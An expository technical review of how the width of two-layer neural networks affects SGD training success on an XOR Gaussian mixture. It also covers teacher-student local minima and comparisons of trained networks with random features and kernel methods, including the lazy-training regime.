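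### How each unit ends up at a cluster

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) explains what separates successful starts from unsuccessful ones. They used the same mixture and trained both layers with online SGD, but replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and added a small penalty on large weights. They proved that the order parameters follow deterministic equations as D grows, then let the noise shrink to zero to find all the resting points.

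If a unit has a positive output weight, training strengthens its response to inputs labelled +1 and weakens its response to inputs labelled −1. At the start, its weight vector has a small random overlap with μ. If that overlap is positive, the unit is active on the cluster at μ but not on the one at −μ, so only the cluster at μ can pull the weight vector towards itself, and the vector turns towards μ. If the overlap is negative, the vector turns towards −μ. In either case, the overlap with ν shrinks to zero, because whichever ν cluster activates the unit is labelled −1, and training weakens the unit's response to it. A unit with a negative output weight behaves in the same way with μ and ν exchanged.

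Two random signs therefore assign each unit to one of four clusters. The sign of the unit's output weight determines the cluster's label, and the sign of one initial overlap determines which of the two clusters with that label it is.

The low-noise equations also explain why the output weight vₖ keeps its sign. Under these equations, the difference vₖ² − (wₖ·μ)² − (wₖ·ν)² decays exponentially but never changes sign. It starts positive because the initial output weights are of order 1 and the initial overlaps are only of order 1/√D. If vₖ reached zero, the difference would be zero or negative, so vₖ cannot cross zero.

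A run succeeds quickly if every group has at least one unit. If the group for the cluster at −μ is empty, the network misclassifies almost all of that cluster, which is a quarter of the data. The unit at μ is inactive there, while the two ν units still respond to noise, and their output weights push the prediction toward −1.

The same analysis shows why successful networks of different widths end with the same error. At a good resting point of the low-noise equations, the squared output weights within each group add up to ln((1 − 4α)/(4α)), where α is the strength of the weight penalty and must be below 1/8. That sum is also the strength of the group's response to its own cluster. With α = 0.1, it equals 0.41 whether the group has one unit or ten. In a wider network the same total is split among more units, so the network computes the same function at every width.

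### The probability of success

Ben Arous and colleagues give the probability that no group is empty as

(1/2ᴷ) Σₖ C(K, k) (1 − 2^(1−k)) (1 − 2^(1+k−K)),

where k runs from 2 to K − 2 and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of K. Here k counts the units with positive output weights. The first bracket is the probability that these k units do not all choose the same μ cluster, and the second is the corresponding probability for the other K − k units and the ν clusters.

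There is a simpler way to count. Each unit is like a ball that falls into one of four boxes at random, and the run succeeds if no box stays empty. A given box is empty with probability (3/4)ᴷ. Subtracting this for all four boxes removes runs with two empty boxes twice, so the six pairs have to go back in, and a similar correction follows for three empty boxes:

probability of success = 1 − 4(3/4)ᴷ + 6(1/2)ᴷ − 4(1/4)ᴷ.

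Expanding Ben Arous and colleagues' sum gives the same expression. For K = 4 it equals 3/32, because all four units have to fall into different boxes.

| Hidden units K | Probability of success | Number of four-unit runs with the same chance of at least one success | Average share of data in clusters with no unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% | 1 | 32% |
| 6 | 38% | 5 | 18% |
| 8 | 62% | 10 | 10% |
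| 10 | 78% | 15 | 5.6% |
| 12 | 87% | 21 | 3.2% |
| 16 | 96% | 33 | 1.0% |

A network with four units, exactly the right number for the XOR mixture, still fails on about nine runs out of ten. Ben Arous and colleagues trained this network 500 times at D = 500 and α = 0.1, for 50,000 steps per run, and the share of successful runs matched the predicted 3/32. All their XOR simulations used four units, so the figures for wider networks come only from the theory.

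The last column is (3/4)ᴷ, the probability that a given cluster has no unit. In the low-noise limit, a network makes mistakes only in such clusters, so this column is an upper limit on the error averaged over all runs. The limit falls from 32% with four units to 1% with sixteen, although successful runs have zero error at both widths.

The formula does not predict Refinetti and colleagues' success rates, because they used a different loss, no weight penalty and substantial noise. It gives the probability that a run succeeds on the first, fast timescale. A run that fails arrives at a resting point with an empty group. Without noise it stays there, but the resting point is unstable, so with some noise the run may eventually escape, on a much longer timescale.

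### Restarts and lottery tickets

An alternative to widening a network is to train a small one several times and keep the best result. By the formula, one run with eight units succeeds 62.3% of the time, and the best of ten runs with four units succeeds 62.6% of the time. The ten runs train 40 hidden units in total, so they take about five times as much computation per step. For wider networks, each additional unit cuts the probability of failure by about a quarter, roughly the same reduction as three more four-unit runs.

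Training one wide network is more efficient than training several small ones because the wide network can combine units that would otherwise be in separate runs. Ten four-unit networks contain ten sets of four units, and at least one of those sets has to cover all four clusters. A single network of 40 units contains 91,390 sets of four, and it succeeds if any one of them covers all four clusters. All ten small networks fail together 37% of the time, while the wide network fails about once in 25,000 runs.

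Ben Arous and colleagues describe their result as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that large networks do well because they are more likely to contain a small subnetwork that starts with suitable weights. The hypothesis fits the way success depends on the initial weights, but it fits what happens afterwards less well, because the surplus units in the XOR mixture don't drop out. Instead, each joins a group of units and performs part of that group's function.

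### Noise and easier examples

In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024), Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with biases and to noise that does not vanish. They solved the order-parameter equations numerically from many random starts and reported the average loss over all of them. They raised the learning rate in proportion to √K to keep the effective step size comparable.

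Wider networks had a lower average loss over a broad range of noise levels, as expected when the average includes unsuccessful runs. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also counted how many of the four clusters had a unit aligned with them after training, and wide networks more often had one for every cluster. When the noise was very strong, training ended before networks of any width did much better than chance.

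They mainly asked whether a curriculum, in which easy examples come first, could have the same effect as extra units. They started training with the cluster centres at three times their normal distance from the origin, then steadily reduced that distance to normal over the first tenth of the run. With four units and a moderate amount of noise, the curriculum improved both the loss and the number of clusters covered. With many units its advantage disappeared, because the networks covered every cluster without it.

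With little noise, the curriculum left slightly fewer clusters covered. A little noise early in training can move a unit away from a cluster that already has another unit, and the curriculum's stronger signal suppresses this by committing each unit to the nearest suitable cluster. When noise is present, the initial signs therefore don't fully determine which clusters are covered, and the success formula is at best an approximation.

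Some newer theorems remove the risk of a bad random initialization by assuming a very wide network. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proved that SGD can learn the XOR of two coordinates from close to the fewest samples possible when all inputs are ±1. Gaussian inputs are harder because they can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. That case stayed open until *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) proved that training both layers with SGD succeeds with high probability.

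The 2026 theorem requires a width that grows as a power of D, so it doesn't cover networks with eight or sixteen units. Its bound on the expected loss also shrinks extremely slowly, like 1/√(log log D), which is still about 0.6 when D is a million. The guarantee is stronger for points well away from the boundary, which the trained network classifies correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as D grows.

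### XOR with a fixed set of examples

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, found the same kind of failure on the original XOR problem, which has four inputs, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). They fixed half the output weights at 1 and half at −1 and trained only the first layer, using gradient descent on all four examples at once. They proved that a network with four units has at least a 75% chance of getting one or more inputs wrong. With more than 32 units, training has an over 99% chance of reaching a perfect solution.

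The 75% follows from the box-counting argument. The two positive units have an even chance of starting on opposite sides, and so do the two negative ones, so in one run out of four every input has a unit. In the theory of Ben Arous and colleagues, the output weights have random signs, and four units split evenly between positive and negative only 3/8 of the time. Multiplying 3/8 by 1/4 gives their success rate of 3/32, or 9.4%. Balancing the signs by design would therefore raise the success rate of a four-unit network from 9.4% to 25%, and that of an eight-unit network from 62% to 77%.

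Brutzkus and Globerson then made the task harder to study test error as well as convergence. Each input was a list of pairs of ±1 values, and its label was positive if at least one pair was (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Their network applied the same hidden units to every pair and kept each unit's largest response, so it had more layers than the two-layer networks above. Four units were still enough to represent the rule.

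In one experiment, 100 networks were trained at each width, each on a new set of 12 examples. With four hidden units, 62 runs fitted all 12 training examples, compared with 79 with six units and 94 with eight. From 20 units upwards, every run succeeded. Test error kept falling with width even among the runs that had fitted the training set perfectly.

A small network can fit the training set without learning the whole rule. If every positive training example contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a network that detects only one of them makes no training errors, but it misclassifies a test example that contains only the other. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that, on training sets where every example contains all the patterns its label allows, four-unit networks end at such an incomplete solution with a probability of at least about 69%. Networks with at least 240 units learn the correct rule more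 than 99% of the time.

Whether width improves successful runs depends on what counts as success. Refinetti and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it reached the optimal solution, which requires covering every cluster. A perfect fit to 12 examples is a weaker requirement, and some runs that meet it have the same gaps in coverage as the failed runs on the XOR mixture.

An experiment on MNIST digits suggests that finding useful features matters more than having many of them. Brutzkus and Globerson trained a network with 120 small image filters, sorted the filters into four clusters and used the cluster centres as the starting filters of a new four-filter network. They kept the directions of these filters fixed and trained the rest. The new network did better than a four-filter network trained from random weights, and it nearly matched the large network.

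### Local minima in teacher-student training

On other tasks, the obstacle is a local minimum, a point where every small change in the weights increases the error though a better solution exists. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, pointed out that this difficulty disappears in networks with at least as many hidden units as training samples. With random first-layer weights, the vectors of hidden-unit outputs for the training samples are then generally linearly independent, so some choice of output weights fits any labels. Finding those weights is a convex problem, which has no bad local minima. Livni and colleagues stressed that networks of this size will overfit in any reasonable setting, but they took the result as a sign that training gets easier as networks grow.

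Far fewer extra units may be enough. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained ReLU students on ReLU teachers with perpendicular weight vectors, keeping all output weights at 1. They used gradient descent on the exact expected error, so sampling noise and training set size could not affect the outcome. They did 1,000 runs from random weights for every combination of teacher and student sizes up to 20 in which the student was at least as wide as the teacher.

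Whenever a run stopped at a point with a clearly positive error, a computer-assisted proof showed that a local minimum lay nearby. The proof checks that the slope at the point is almost zero, the error curves upwards in every direction, and this curvature cannot change too quickly. Together these conditions imply that the error is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at its centre, so the point with the lowest error inside the sphere must be a local minimum.

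Students as wide as their teachers had local minima that trapped gradient descent at every size from 6 to 20 units, and larger networks got trapped more often. One extra unit made trapping much rarer, although computer checks still confirmed local minima in several cases, such as a nine-unit student with an eight-unit teacher. With two or more extra units, no run got trapped. Gradient descent may have missed some minima, though, and Safran and Shamir only conjectured that sufficiently wide students have none.

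Arjevani and Field (2022) proved in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that when the weights at a bad minimum have a symmetric pattern, adding units can turn the minimum into a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in at least one direction. This partly explains why wider networks succeed on more training runs. Less symmetric minima require more added units.

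The number of extra units needed to make failure rare varies between tasks. Two were enough in Safran and Shamir's teacher-student experiments, but on the XOR mixture two extra units raise the success rate only to 38%. To help on the XOR mixture, an extra unit has to start in a group that has no other units, while in the teacher-student problem it can turn a local minimum into a point that training can escape.

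### Tasks where width affects only speed

Some tasks have no bad minima, so extra width can't help by avoiding them. In *Escaping mediocrity*, Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied a target function, the teacher, that squares a single weighted sum of the inputs and adds noise of variance σ². Their student network averages the outputs of K units, each of which squares its own weighted sum, and they kept every first-layer weight vector at a fixed length. With one unit, the only minima of the expected error are the teacher's weight vector and its negative, and both are perfect solutions. Training is difficult at the start, where a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to the teacher's and the error is almost flat in nearly every direction.

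Online SGD needs on the order of D log D samples to leave this region, whatever the width. Arnaboldi and colleagues derived the constant in front. At the best learning rate for each width, and ignoring a small change inside the logarithm, their formula makes the number of samples proportional to

1 + 1/K + 4/K² + σ²/2.

Without noise, this equals 6 for one unit, 1.5 for four units and 1 for infinitely many. Adding units can therefore reduce it by at most a factor of six, and four units already reduce it by a factor of four. With noise of variance 1, the largest possible reduction is a factor of 4.3. Arnaboldi and colleagues derived these results with the output weights fixed at 1, but in simulations with 20 and 50 units, training the output weights hardly changed the time needed to escape.

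The saving comes from a higher learning rate. Averaging over more units makes each step less noisy, so the best η/K grows by the same factor as the saving. Bocchi and colleagues found a much smaller speedup of 6% or 7%, also for squared units, because they compared networks at the same rescaled learning rate.

Surplus units can also slow training. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) studied students with output weights of 1 learning from a teacher with one ReLU unit, again using the exact expected error. A one-unit student approaches zero error exponentially fast. Xu and Du proved that when the student has two or more units and starts from small random weights, its error falls only in proportion to 1/T³, where T is the training time.

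The slowdown occurs near the end of training, when all the student's weight vectors point in nearly the right direction and add up to almost exactly the teacher's vector. Suppose two of them still tilt away from the teacher's direction by a small angle ε, on opposite sides. Their errors cancel except on inputs in a thin wedge, where one unit is active and the other is inactive. An input falls in the wedge with probability proportional to ε, and the squared error there is proportional to ε², so the expected error is proportional to ε³. The gradient, the slope of this error, is proportional to ε². Since ε shrinks at a rate proportional to ε², it falls as 1/T, and the expected error falls as 1/T³.

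The same reasoning explains the 1/t² decay that Richert and colleagues found in sigmoidal networks. Sigmoidal curves have no kink, so opposite tilts cancel almost everywhere and leave an expected error proportional to ε⁴. The gradient is then proportional to ε³, so ε falls as 1/√t and the error falls as 1/t².

Exponential and cubic decay differ most when the target error is very small. Under the 1/T³ law, the wider student must train ten times as long in total to reduce its error by a factor of 1,000, whereas a one-unit student needs only a fixed number of additional steps. Noisy labels make this difference less important, because at a constant learning rate the error stops falling once it reaches the level set by the noise. A single ReLU unit also learns this teacher reliably, so the extra units slow training without preventing any failed runs.

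## Whether width changes which architecture wins

Refinetti and colleagues used the XOR mixture mainly to compare architectures. They trained the two-layer network and the random features model with online SGD and squared error, and gave the network ten hidden units instead of four so that more runs would converge.

The six extra hidden units did not determine the outcome of the comparison. Refinetti and colleagues also calculated the final error of a network with only four hidden units, and it was close to the best possible error at every noise level they plotted. Random features matched it only when the noise was very weak. The four-unit network's order parameters obey 26 equations, but the symmetry of the mixture leaves only four unknowns at the end of training, which are two angles between weight vectors and cluster centres and two weight lengths.

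### The lowest error any classifier can reach

The best possible error follows from the overlap between the clusters. At an input x, the density of examples labelled +1 is proportional to cosh(μ·x/σ²), which is the sum of the contributions from the clusters at μ and −μ. The density of examples labelled −1 is proportional to cosh(ν·x/σ²), with the same constant. The share of inputs at x that have the label +1 is therefore

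cosh(μ·x/σ²) / [cosh(μ·x/σ²) + cosh(ν·x/σ²)].

The probability that x has the label +1 exceeds one half exactly when |μ·x| is larger than |ν·x|, so four ReLU units can compute the best rule. Suppose σ² = 0.1, μ·x = 0.6 and ν·x = 0.4. Then 88% of the inputs at that point have the label +1 and 12% have −1. A classifier has to give them all the same answer, so it gets at least 12% of them wrong, however many hidden units it has.

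Averaged over all inputs, the error of this rule is 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that noise carries a point across a given one of its two boundary lines. Each line lies 1/√2 from every centre, so

q = ½(1 − erf(1/(2σ))),

where erf(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable stays within √2 z standard deviations of its mean. Substituting q gives

best possible error = ½(1 − erf(1/(2σ))²).

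This is about 0.16% at σ² = 0.05 (the noise level of the simulations), about 2.5% at σ² = 0.1, and 36% at σ² = 1.

Trained networks come close to this limit but do not quite reach it. When Refinetti and colleagues followed an eight-unit network through training, its weight vectors first lined up with the four centres, which is the best arrangement for classification. Because training minimises squared error, the vectors then turned slightly away, towards a solution with a lower squared error but slightly lower accuracy.

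### What random features do to the cluster centres

A random feature applies the activation ψ to the sum fᵢ·x/√D, where fᵢ is a vector of D independent standard Gaussian numbers. The input x is a cluster centre c plus noise. The centre contributes mᵢ = fᵢ·c/√D to the sum, which is typically about 1/√D in size because c has length 1. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation σ. With D = 10,000 and σ² = 0.1, the centre shifts the sum by about 0.01 and the noise by about 0.3.

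Because mᵢ is so small, the average value of a feature within a cluster is approximately

A + B mᵢ + ½ C mᵢ²,

where A, B and C are the average value, slope and curvature of ψ under the noise alone. Refinetti and colleagues showed that when P is proportional to D, only the first two terms matter. The clusters at μ and −μ then have average features A + B fᵢ·μ/√D and A − B fᵢ·μ/√D. Their midpoint is A, and so is the midpoint of the two clusters labelled −1. The four centres therefore form another XOR pattern in the space of features, and the spread around each centre is the same to leading order. The output weights can only draw a flat boundary in that space, and no flat boundary separates the classes.

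The curvature term does distinguish the labels. It changes the average of feature i by an amount that differs between the two labels in proportion to

[(fᵢ·μ)² − (fᵢ·ν)²] / D.

Each difference is of order 1/D, and suitable output weights can add up P of them to give a signal of order P/D. The noise in the features adds up to order √P. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore of order √P/D, so the model needs about D² features for the signal to match the noise. For ReLU features, C is proportional to 1/σ and the noise in each feature is proportional to σ, so the ratio including σ is of order √P/(σ²D).

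Refinetti and colleagues found the same scale from their exact error formula, which assumes many more samples than features. Error curves for different values of D, P and σ fell onto a single curve when plotted against σ√D/P^(1/4), which is one over the square root of that signal-to-noise ratio. Too few samples can limit the model just as too few features can, so they replaced P with the smaller of n and P. They took this step from earlier work on random features and did not derive it for the mixture. The quantity that controls the error is then

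σ√D / min(n, P)^(1/4).

Random features do well when this ratio is small and fall to chance, an error of 50%, when it is large. For σ² = 0.1 it takes these values:

| Input dimensions D | Smaller of n and P | Controlling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2D = 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2D = 20,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | D² = 1 million | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | D² = 100 million | 0.32 |

If n and P grow in proportion to D, the ratio grows only as D^(1/4), so performance falls slowly towards chance. Random features with P = 2D still do better than chance at D = 1,000.

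Newer theorems support this explanation. In *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) studied random features on the same mixture. They examined whether the most prominent eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between samples, measured in feature space, line up with the labels. When n and P are proportional to D and the noise level is fixed, these eigenvectors can reveal the four clusters, but their overlap with the labels tends to zero. They can overlap with the labels if 1/σ² grows as √n, or if n and P both grow as D², because either condition stops the controlling ratio from growing.

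In both cases the activation also needs a nonzero average curvature C. For tanh, C is zero because the curvature at z cancels the curvature at −z. Tanh features therefore fail in every regime Cranston and colleagues considered. Their theorems require smoother activations than ReLU, though smooth functions can approximate it closely. The theorems also describe eigenvectors rather than test error, so they confirm where random features start to detect the labels but not the exact error curve.

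### Three signal-to-noise regimes

Refinetti and colleagues compared the two models in three regimes, which differ in how the distances between cluster centres grow with D while σ stays fixed.

| Regime | Cluster centres | Trained network | Random features, P = 2D | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low signal-to-noise | distances stay fixed | close to the best possible error at every D | approaches chance as D grows | trained network |
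| High signal-to-noise | distances grow as √D | error tends to zero | error tends to zero | tie for large D |
| Mixed | distances grow as √D in one direction and stay fixed in the other | lower error than random features | better than chance, but no improvement as D grows | trained network |

The controlling ratio explains the tie. Moving the centres √D times farther apart has the same effect as dividing the noise by √D, so the ratio becomes σ/min(n, P)^(1/4), which tends to zero even when P is only 2D. The centres are then far enough apart for the ReLU's nonlinearity to act on them, and the classes become linearly separable in feature space.

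In the mixed regime, the four centres form a long rectangle. The long side is large enough for the nonlinearity to separate some of the structure, so random features do better than chance. But the short side stays at a fixed length, and so does the corresponding distance in feature space between clusters with opposite labels, so these clusters keep overlapping whatever the value of D.

### Adding units to one model or the other

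Adding hidden units to the trained network cannot change its ranking against random features in the low signal-to-noise regime, because a successful four-unit network is already close to the best possible error. Even a three-unit network would beat random features when D is large and the noise within clusters is weak, because it can cover three of the four clusters, which gives an error of about 25%, compared with 50% for random features.

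Stuck runs could still distort the ranking if the comparison averaged over all runs. In the low-noise theory of Ben Arous and colleagues, the average error of four-unit networks is at most 32%. An average error of 32% is lower than that of random features when they perform at chance, but it could be higher than theirs at moderate D, where random features do better than chance.

Raising both the number of samples n and the number of features P to D² does change the outcome for random features. At D = 1,000, this requires a million samples and a million features, each with 1,000 fixed random weights, whereas the ten-unit network has 10,010 weights in total. Adding features alone does not help once P exceeds n, so even a kernel method, which corresponds to infinitely many random features, stays at chance if n grows only in proportion to D and the noise level is fixed.

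*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* proves that a trained network can learn XOR with ±1 inputs from D times a power of log D samples, where D is the input dimension. This holds for every width from a power of log D to a power of D. The kernel method that approximates a lazily trained network needs on the order of D² samples for the same task. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) has a similar result for networks with squared activations and fixed output weights, where 20 hidden units are enough for any D.

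These results describe growth rates and do not settle the comparison at practical sizes. The theorem for 20 units requires batches of at least D log¹⁴ D samples, which is less than D² only when D exceeds about 10²⁴. The proof probably requires more samples than necessary, since simulated networks learn from far fewer, but the number they need can still be a large multiple of D. In a low-noise run by Refinetti and colleagues with eight units and D = 1,000, the network's weights came closest to the cluster centres after about 300D samples, or 300,000.

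At D = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, a random features model with 300,000 samples and at least as many features would have a controlling ratio of 0.43, not far above the 0.32 it would have with D² samples and features. So the small number of features is a large part of why random features did worse at this D. The difference in sample requirements matters more at larger D. With D = 1,000,000 and 300D samples, the ratio would be 2.4 even with unlimited features.

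### Comparisons between models of equal size

Other experiments have compared trained networks and random features at equal width or with equal numbers of trained weights.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, compared training both layers with training only the output weights at a fixed width of 1,000 ReLU units. The inputs formed nine clusters on a three-by-three grid in two coordinates, each cluster had a random label, and the other coordinates contained only noise. They varied the number of training samples with the input dimension fixed at 15, then varied the dimension with 256 samples, and averaged 20 runs in each case. Training both layers gave a lower test error as the dimension grew.

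Their theory suggests why. It describes infinitely wide networks trained on a fixed set of examples, and it bounds the test error in terms of how far apart the two classes are. Let R be the maximum length of an input, and Δ the smallest distance between points of different classes after projection onto the best s directions. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the bound is slightly more than

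(R/Δ)^((s+3)/2) / √n.

When both layers are trained, s can be the number of directions that matter, which is two in the experiment, so the exponent is about 2.5. When only the output weights are trained, the bound holds with s = D, so the exponent is about 9 with 15 input dimensions. Training only the output weights also performed worse in the experiment, though a worse upper bound alone would not prove that it does. The proof assumes that training settles on a solution and does not establish how long that takes.

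When Chizat and Bach started training from very large weights with small steps, the network first approached the solution of a kernel method, and only later moved to the one expected from training both layers. A wide network that stops in this first, "lazy" phase has little of the advantage of training both layers, so the claim that extra units don't change the ranking of architectures holds only if the first-layer weights keep changing.

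*Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) also compared trained networks with random features at equal width, using 5D hidden units in each. In one task, the inputs of one class were Gaussian noise, while those of the other were non-Gaussian along a hidden direction. The trained networks needed far fewer samples than random features, so the advantage of training the first layer is not specific to XOR or to very small networks.

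### Why kernels come close on images

Kernel methods have often done well on photographs, although the theory for the XOR mixture might suggest that they should do badly on images with hundreds or thousands of pixels. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, cited eight studies in which suitable kernels replaced neural networks with only a limited loss of performance, and two that found a larger gap for convolutional networks.

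Ghorbani and colleagues compared a trained network with a random features model on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The trained network had 4,096 hidden units and the random features model had 321,126, which gave each model about 3.2 million trained weights. The widths differ because each unit in the trained network has 784 first-layer weights, one per pixel, while each random feature has ten output weights, one per class. They also fitted the corresponding kernel methods, which represent the limit of infinitely many features.

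On the original pictures, the trained network, random features and kernels had comparable accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the high-frequency parts (the fine detail) of both the training and test pictures. All the methods became less accurate, but random features and kernels declined much faster, leaving them clearly behind the trained network. With these 60,000 noisy pictures, adding random features would probably not have reversed the ranking, since even the infinite-width kernels were less accurate than the trained network.

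Ghorbani and colleagues explained the result with an effective dimension. Suppose the correct answer depends on only d₀ of the D input directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along those directions as along the others. The effective dimension is

d_eff = max(d₀, D/r²).

A kernel method needs roughly d_eff^ℓ samples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ, and a random features model also needs roughly d_eff^ℓ features to represent it. Ghorbani and colleagues proved the two requirements separately and conjectured that the smaller of the number of samples n and the number of features P determines the error.

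In the simulations, the inputs had 1,024 directions (D), of which 16 (d₀) were relevant. If all directions have equal variance, learning a quadratic function takes about 1,024² samples (roughly a million). If the relevant directions have at least 64 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension falls to 16 and about 256 samples are enough. The lowest error a two-layer network can reach does not depend on this variance ratio, r. Trained networks lost some accuracy as r decreased, but much less than the kernels did.

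This theory also accounts for the results on the XOR mixture, although its theorems assume that inputs lie on spheres rather than in clusters. The inputs have variance σ² + ½ along μ or ν and σ² in the other directions, so at σ² = 0.1, r² is 6 and the effective dimension is D/6. The smaller effective dimension reduces the number of samples needed, but that number still grows as D². For weak noise, d_eff² is approximately 4σ⁴D². When min(n, P) equals this value, the controlling ratio of Refinetti and colleagues is 0.71 for every D and σ, so the two theories place the transition at the same scale.

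Images resemble the high signal-to-noise regime more than the low one. Most of the variation between natural images is in their low-frequency parts (the broad areas of light and dark), and the labels also depend mostly on those parts. The added high-frequency noise spreads the variation over more directions, which raises the effective dimension.

Ghorbani and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the low-frequency parts of each image with noise that had the same covariance. The labels then depended on finer detail, along directions with less variance. Kernels again lost accuracy faster than networks, on Fashion-MNIST and in a comparison between a small convolutional network and its kernel on CIFAR-10. The noise makes these tasks artificial, but the experiments show that a property of real data, how much the labels depend on high-variance directions, can decide the ranking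 even when neither model changes in width.

### How much first-layer training is needed

The advantage of a trained network also depends on how far training changes its first layer. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* examines networks whose first layer takes a single gradient step before the output weights are fitted to new data. The width, the input dimension and the number of samples grow in proportion. The data come from a Gaussian mixture, but the paper has no XOR example, and the labels depend either on one direction or on the cluster.

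Suppose the learning rate times the largest variance of the inputs grows as D^β. The trained network then has the same test error as a network with a polynomial activation, whose degree depends on β:

- For β below 1/2, the degree is one, so the network does no better than a linear model with added noise.
- For β between 1/2 and 2/3, the degree is two.
- For β between 2/3 and 3/4, the degree is three, and it keeps rising as β approaches 1.

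The linear model is also the standard equivalent of random features when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. In simulations with 400 input dimensions and 500 samples, the network beat this linear model only when β was large enough. For β between about 0.4 and 0.7, more variance in the data and a lower learning rate could also help, even with β fixed. The polynomial model matched the network at every ratio of width to samples in the simulations, so a wide layer does not make up for a step that is too small.

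One step of this kind would help little on the XOR mixture. It mainly adds the average of label times input to each hidden unit's first-layer weights, scaled differently for each unit. The clusters at μ and −μ cancel in this average, as do those at ν and −ν, so it points in no useful direction. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* notes that methods using a single first-layer step need on the order of D² samples for targets of this type, which is no better than a kernel. The advantage of trained networks on XOR therefore depends on taking many steps.

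However, a network can separate the XOR classes without a wider layer if its first-layer weights already contain one well-chosen direction. Cranston and colleagues took random first-layer weights and added a component along the line through the two clusters labelled −1, with a different random strength for each unit. If that component is strong enough, an eigenvector of the features can align with the XOR labels even when n and P are only proportional to D and the noise level is fixed. Most of the layer's weights are still random. In a further experiment, they took first-layer weights from a network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, and a linear method could also separate those classes using the resulting features.

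## What theories of very wide networks say

According to theories of infinitely wide networks, the first-layer weights of a very wide network may barely move during training, so that it behaves like a kernel method, or may move far enough for it to learn features. The outcome depends largely on the factor by which the network multiplies the sum of its hidden units. The same network can show both behaviours. When Chizat and Bach trained a wide network from very large initial weights, it first behaved like a kernel method and only later learned features.

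### How the output factor decides whether units move

Write the network as

φ(x) = α Σₖ vₖ g(λₖ),

where the output weights vₖ start as random numbers of order 1 with random signs. Goldt and colleagues used α = 1 in the experiments described earlier. Papers on very wide networks use 1/√K or 1/K.

Because of the random signs, the K terms mostly cancel at the start, and the initial output is of order α√K. To fit labels of order 1, training has to change the output by about 1 + α√K. Suppose it does so by shifting every λₖ by a small amount s in the helpful direction. These shifts all push the output the same way, so together they change it by about αKs. Setting this equal to the required change gives

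s ≈ 1/(αK) + 1/√K.

One SGD step with learning rate η shifts each λₖ in proportion to ηα, which changes the output in proportion to ηα²K. For training to take the same number of steps at every width, η must be proportional to 1/(α²K).

| Output factor α | Initial output | Shift of each unit | Learning rate for equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order √K | order 1/√K | proportional to 1/K |
| 1/√K | order 1 | order 1/√K | the same at every width |
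| 1/K | order 1/√K | order 1 | proportional to K |

With 10,000 hidden units, each unit shifts by about 0.02 if the factor is 1/√K. If the factor is 1/K, each unit shifts by about 1, which is enough to turn it in a new direction.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, reached the same expression by a more general argument. They compared how quickly the error falls with how quickly the network's derivatives with respect to its weights change. For two-layer networks, the ratio of the second rate to the first is at most of order 1/√K + 1/(αK). Training is therefore lazy in the limit whenever αK grows without bound, but it need not be in the critical case α = 1/K.

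### The kernel limit

When the weights barely move, the output is almost a linear function of them, because each g(λₖ) stays close to its tangent line at the starting point. Fitting a linear function with fixed features is a kernel method. For α = 1/√K, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/K) Σₖ [g(λₖ) g(λ′ₖ) + vₖ² g′(λₖ) g′(λ′ₖ) x·x′/D],

where λₖ and λ′ₖ are the weighted sums of unit k for the inputs x and x′. A gradient step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x, in proportion to Θ(x, x′). The first term in the brackets comes from training the output weights, and on its own it is the kernel of a random features model. The second term comes from training the first layer.

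The kernel is an average over K random units, so its fluctuations between random starts shrink as 1/√K. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it converges to a fixed function as K grows and stays at that function throughout training. Individual units change less as the layer widens, but their combined effect on the output doesn't shrink.

With a constant kernel and squared error, the errors on the training examples follow a linear equation. The component of the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are all positive when the inputs lie on a sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial.

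*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) summarises the result that, as the width grows, the trained network's predictions on new inputs converge uniformly to those of the kernel method, and its test error converges too. Adding units to a network already close to this limit can therefore hardly change its test error. The predictions can stay partly random even at infinite width, because a factor of 1/√K gives an initial output of order 1, and training fully corrects this only at the training inputs. Starting with an output of exactly zero removes that randomness.

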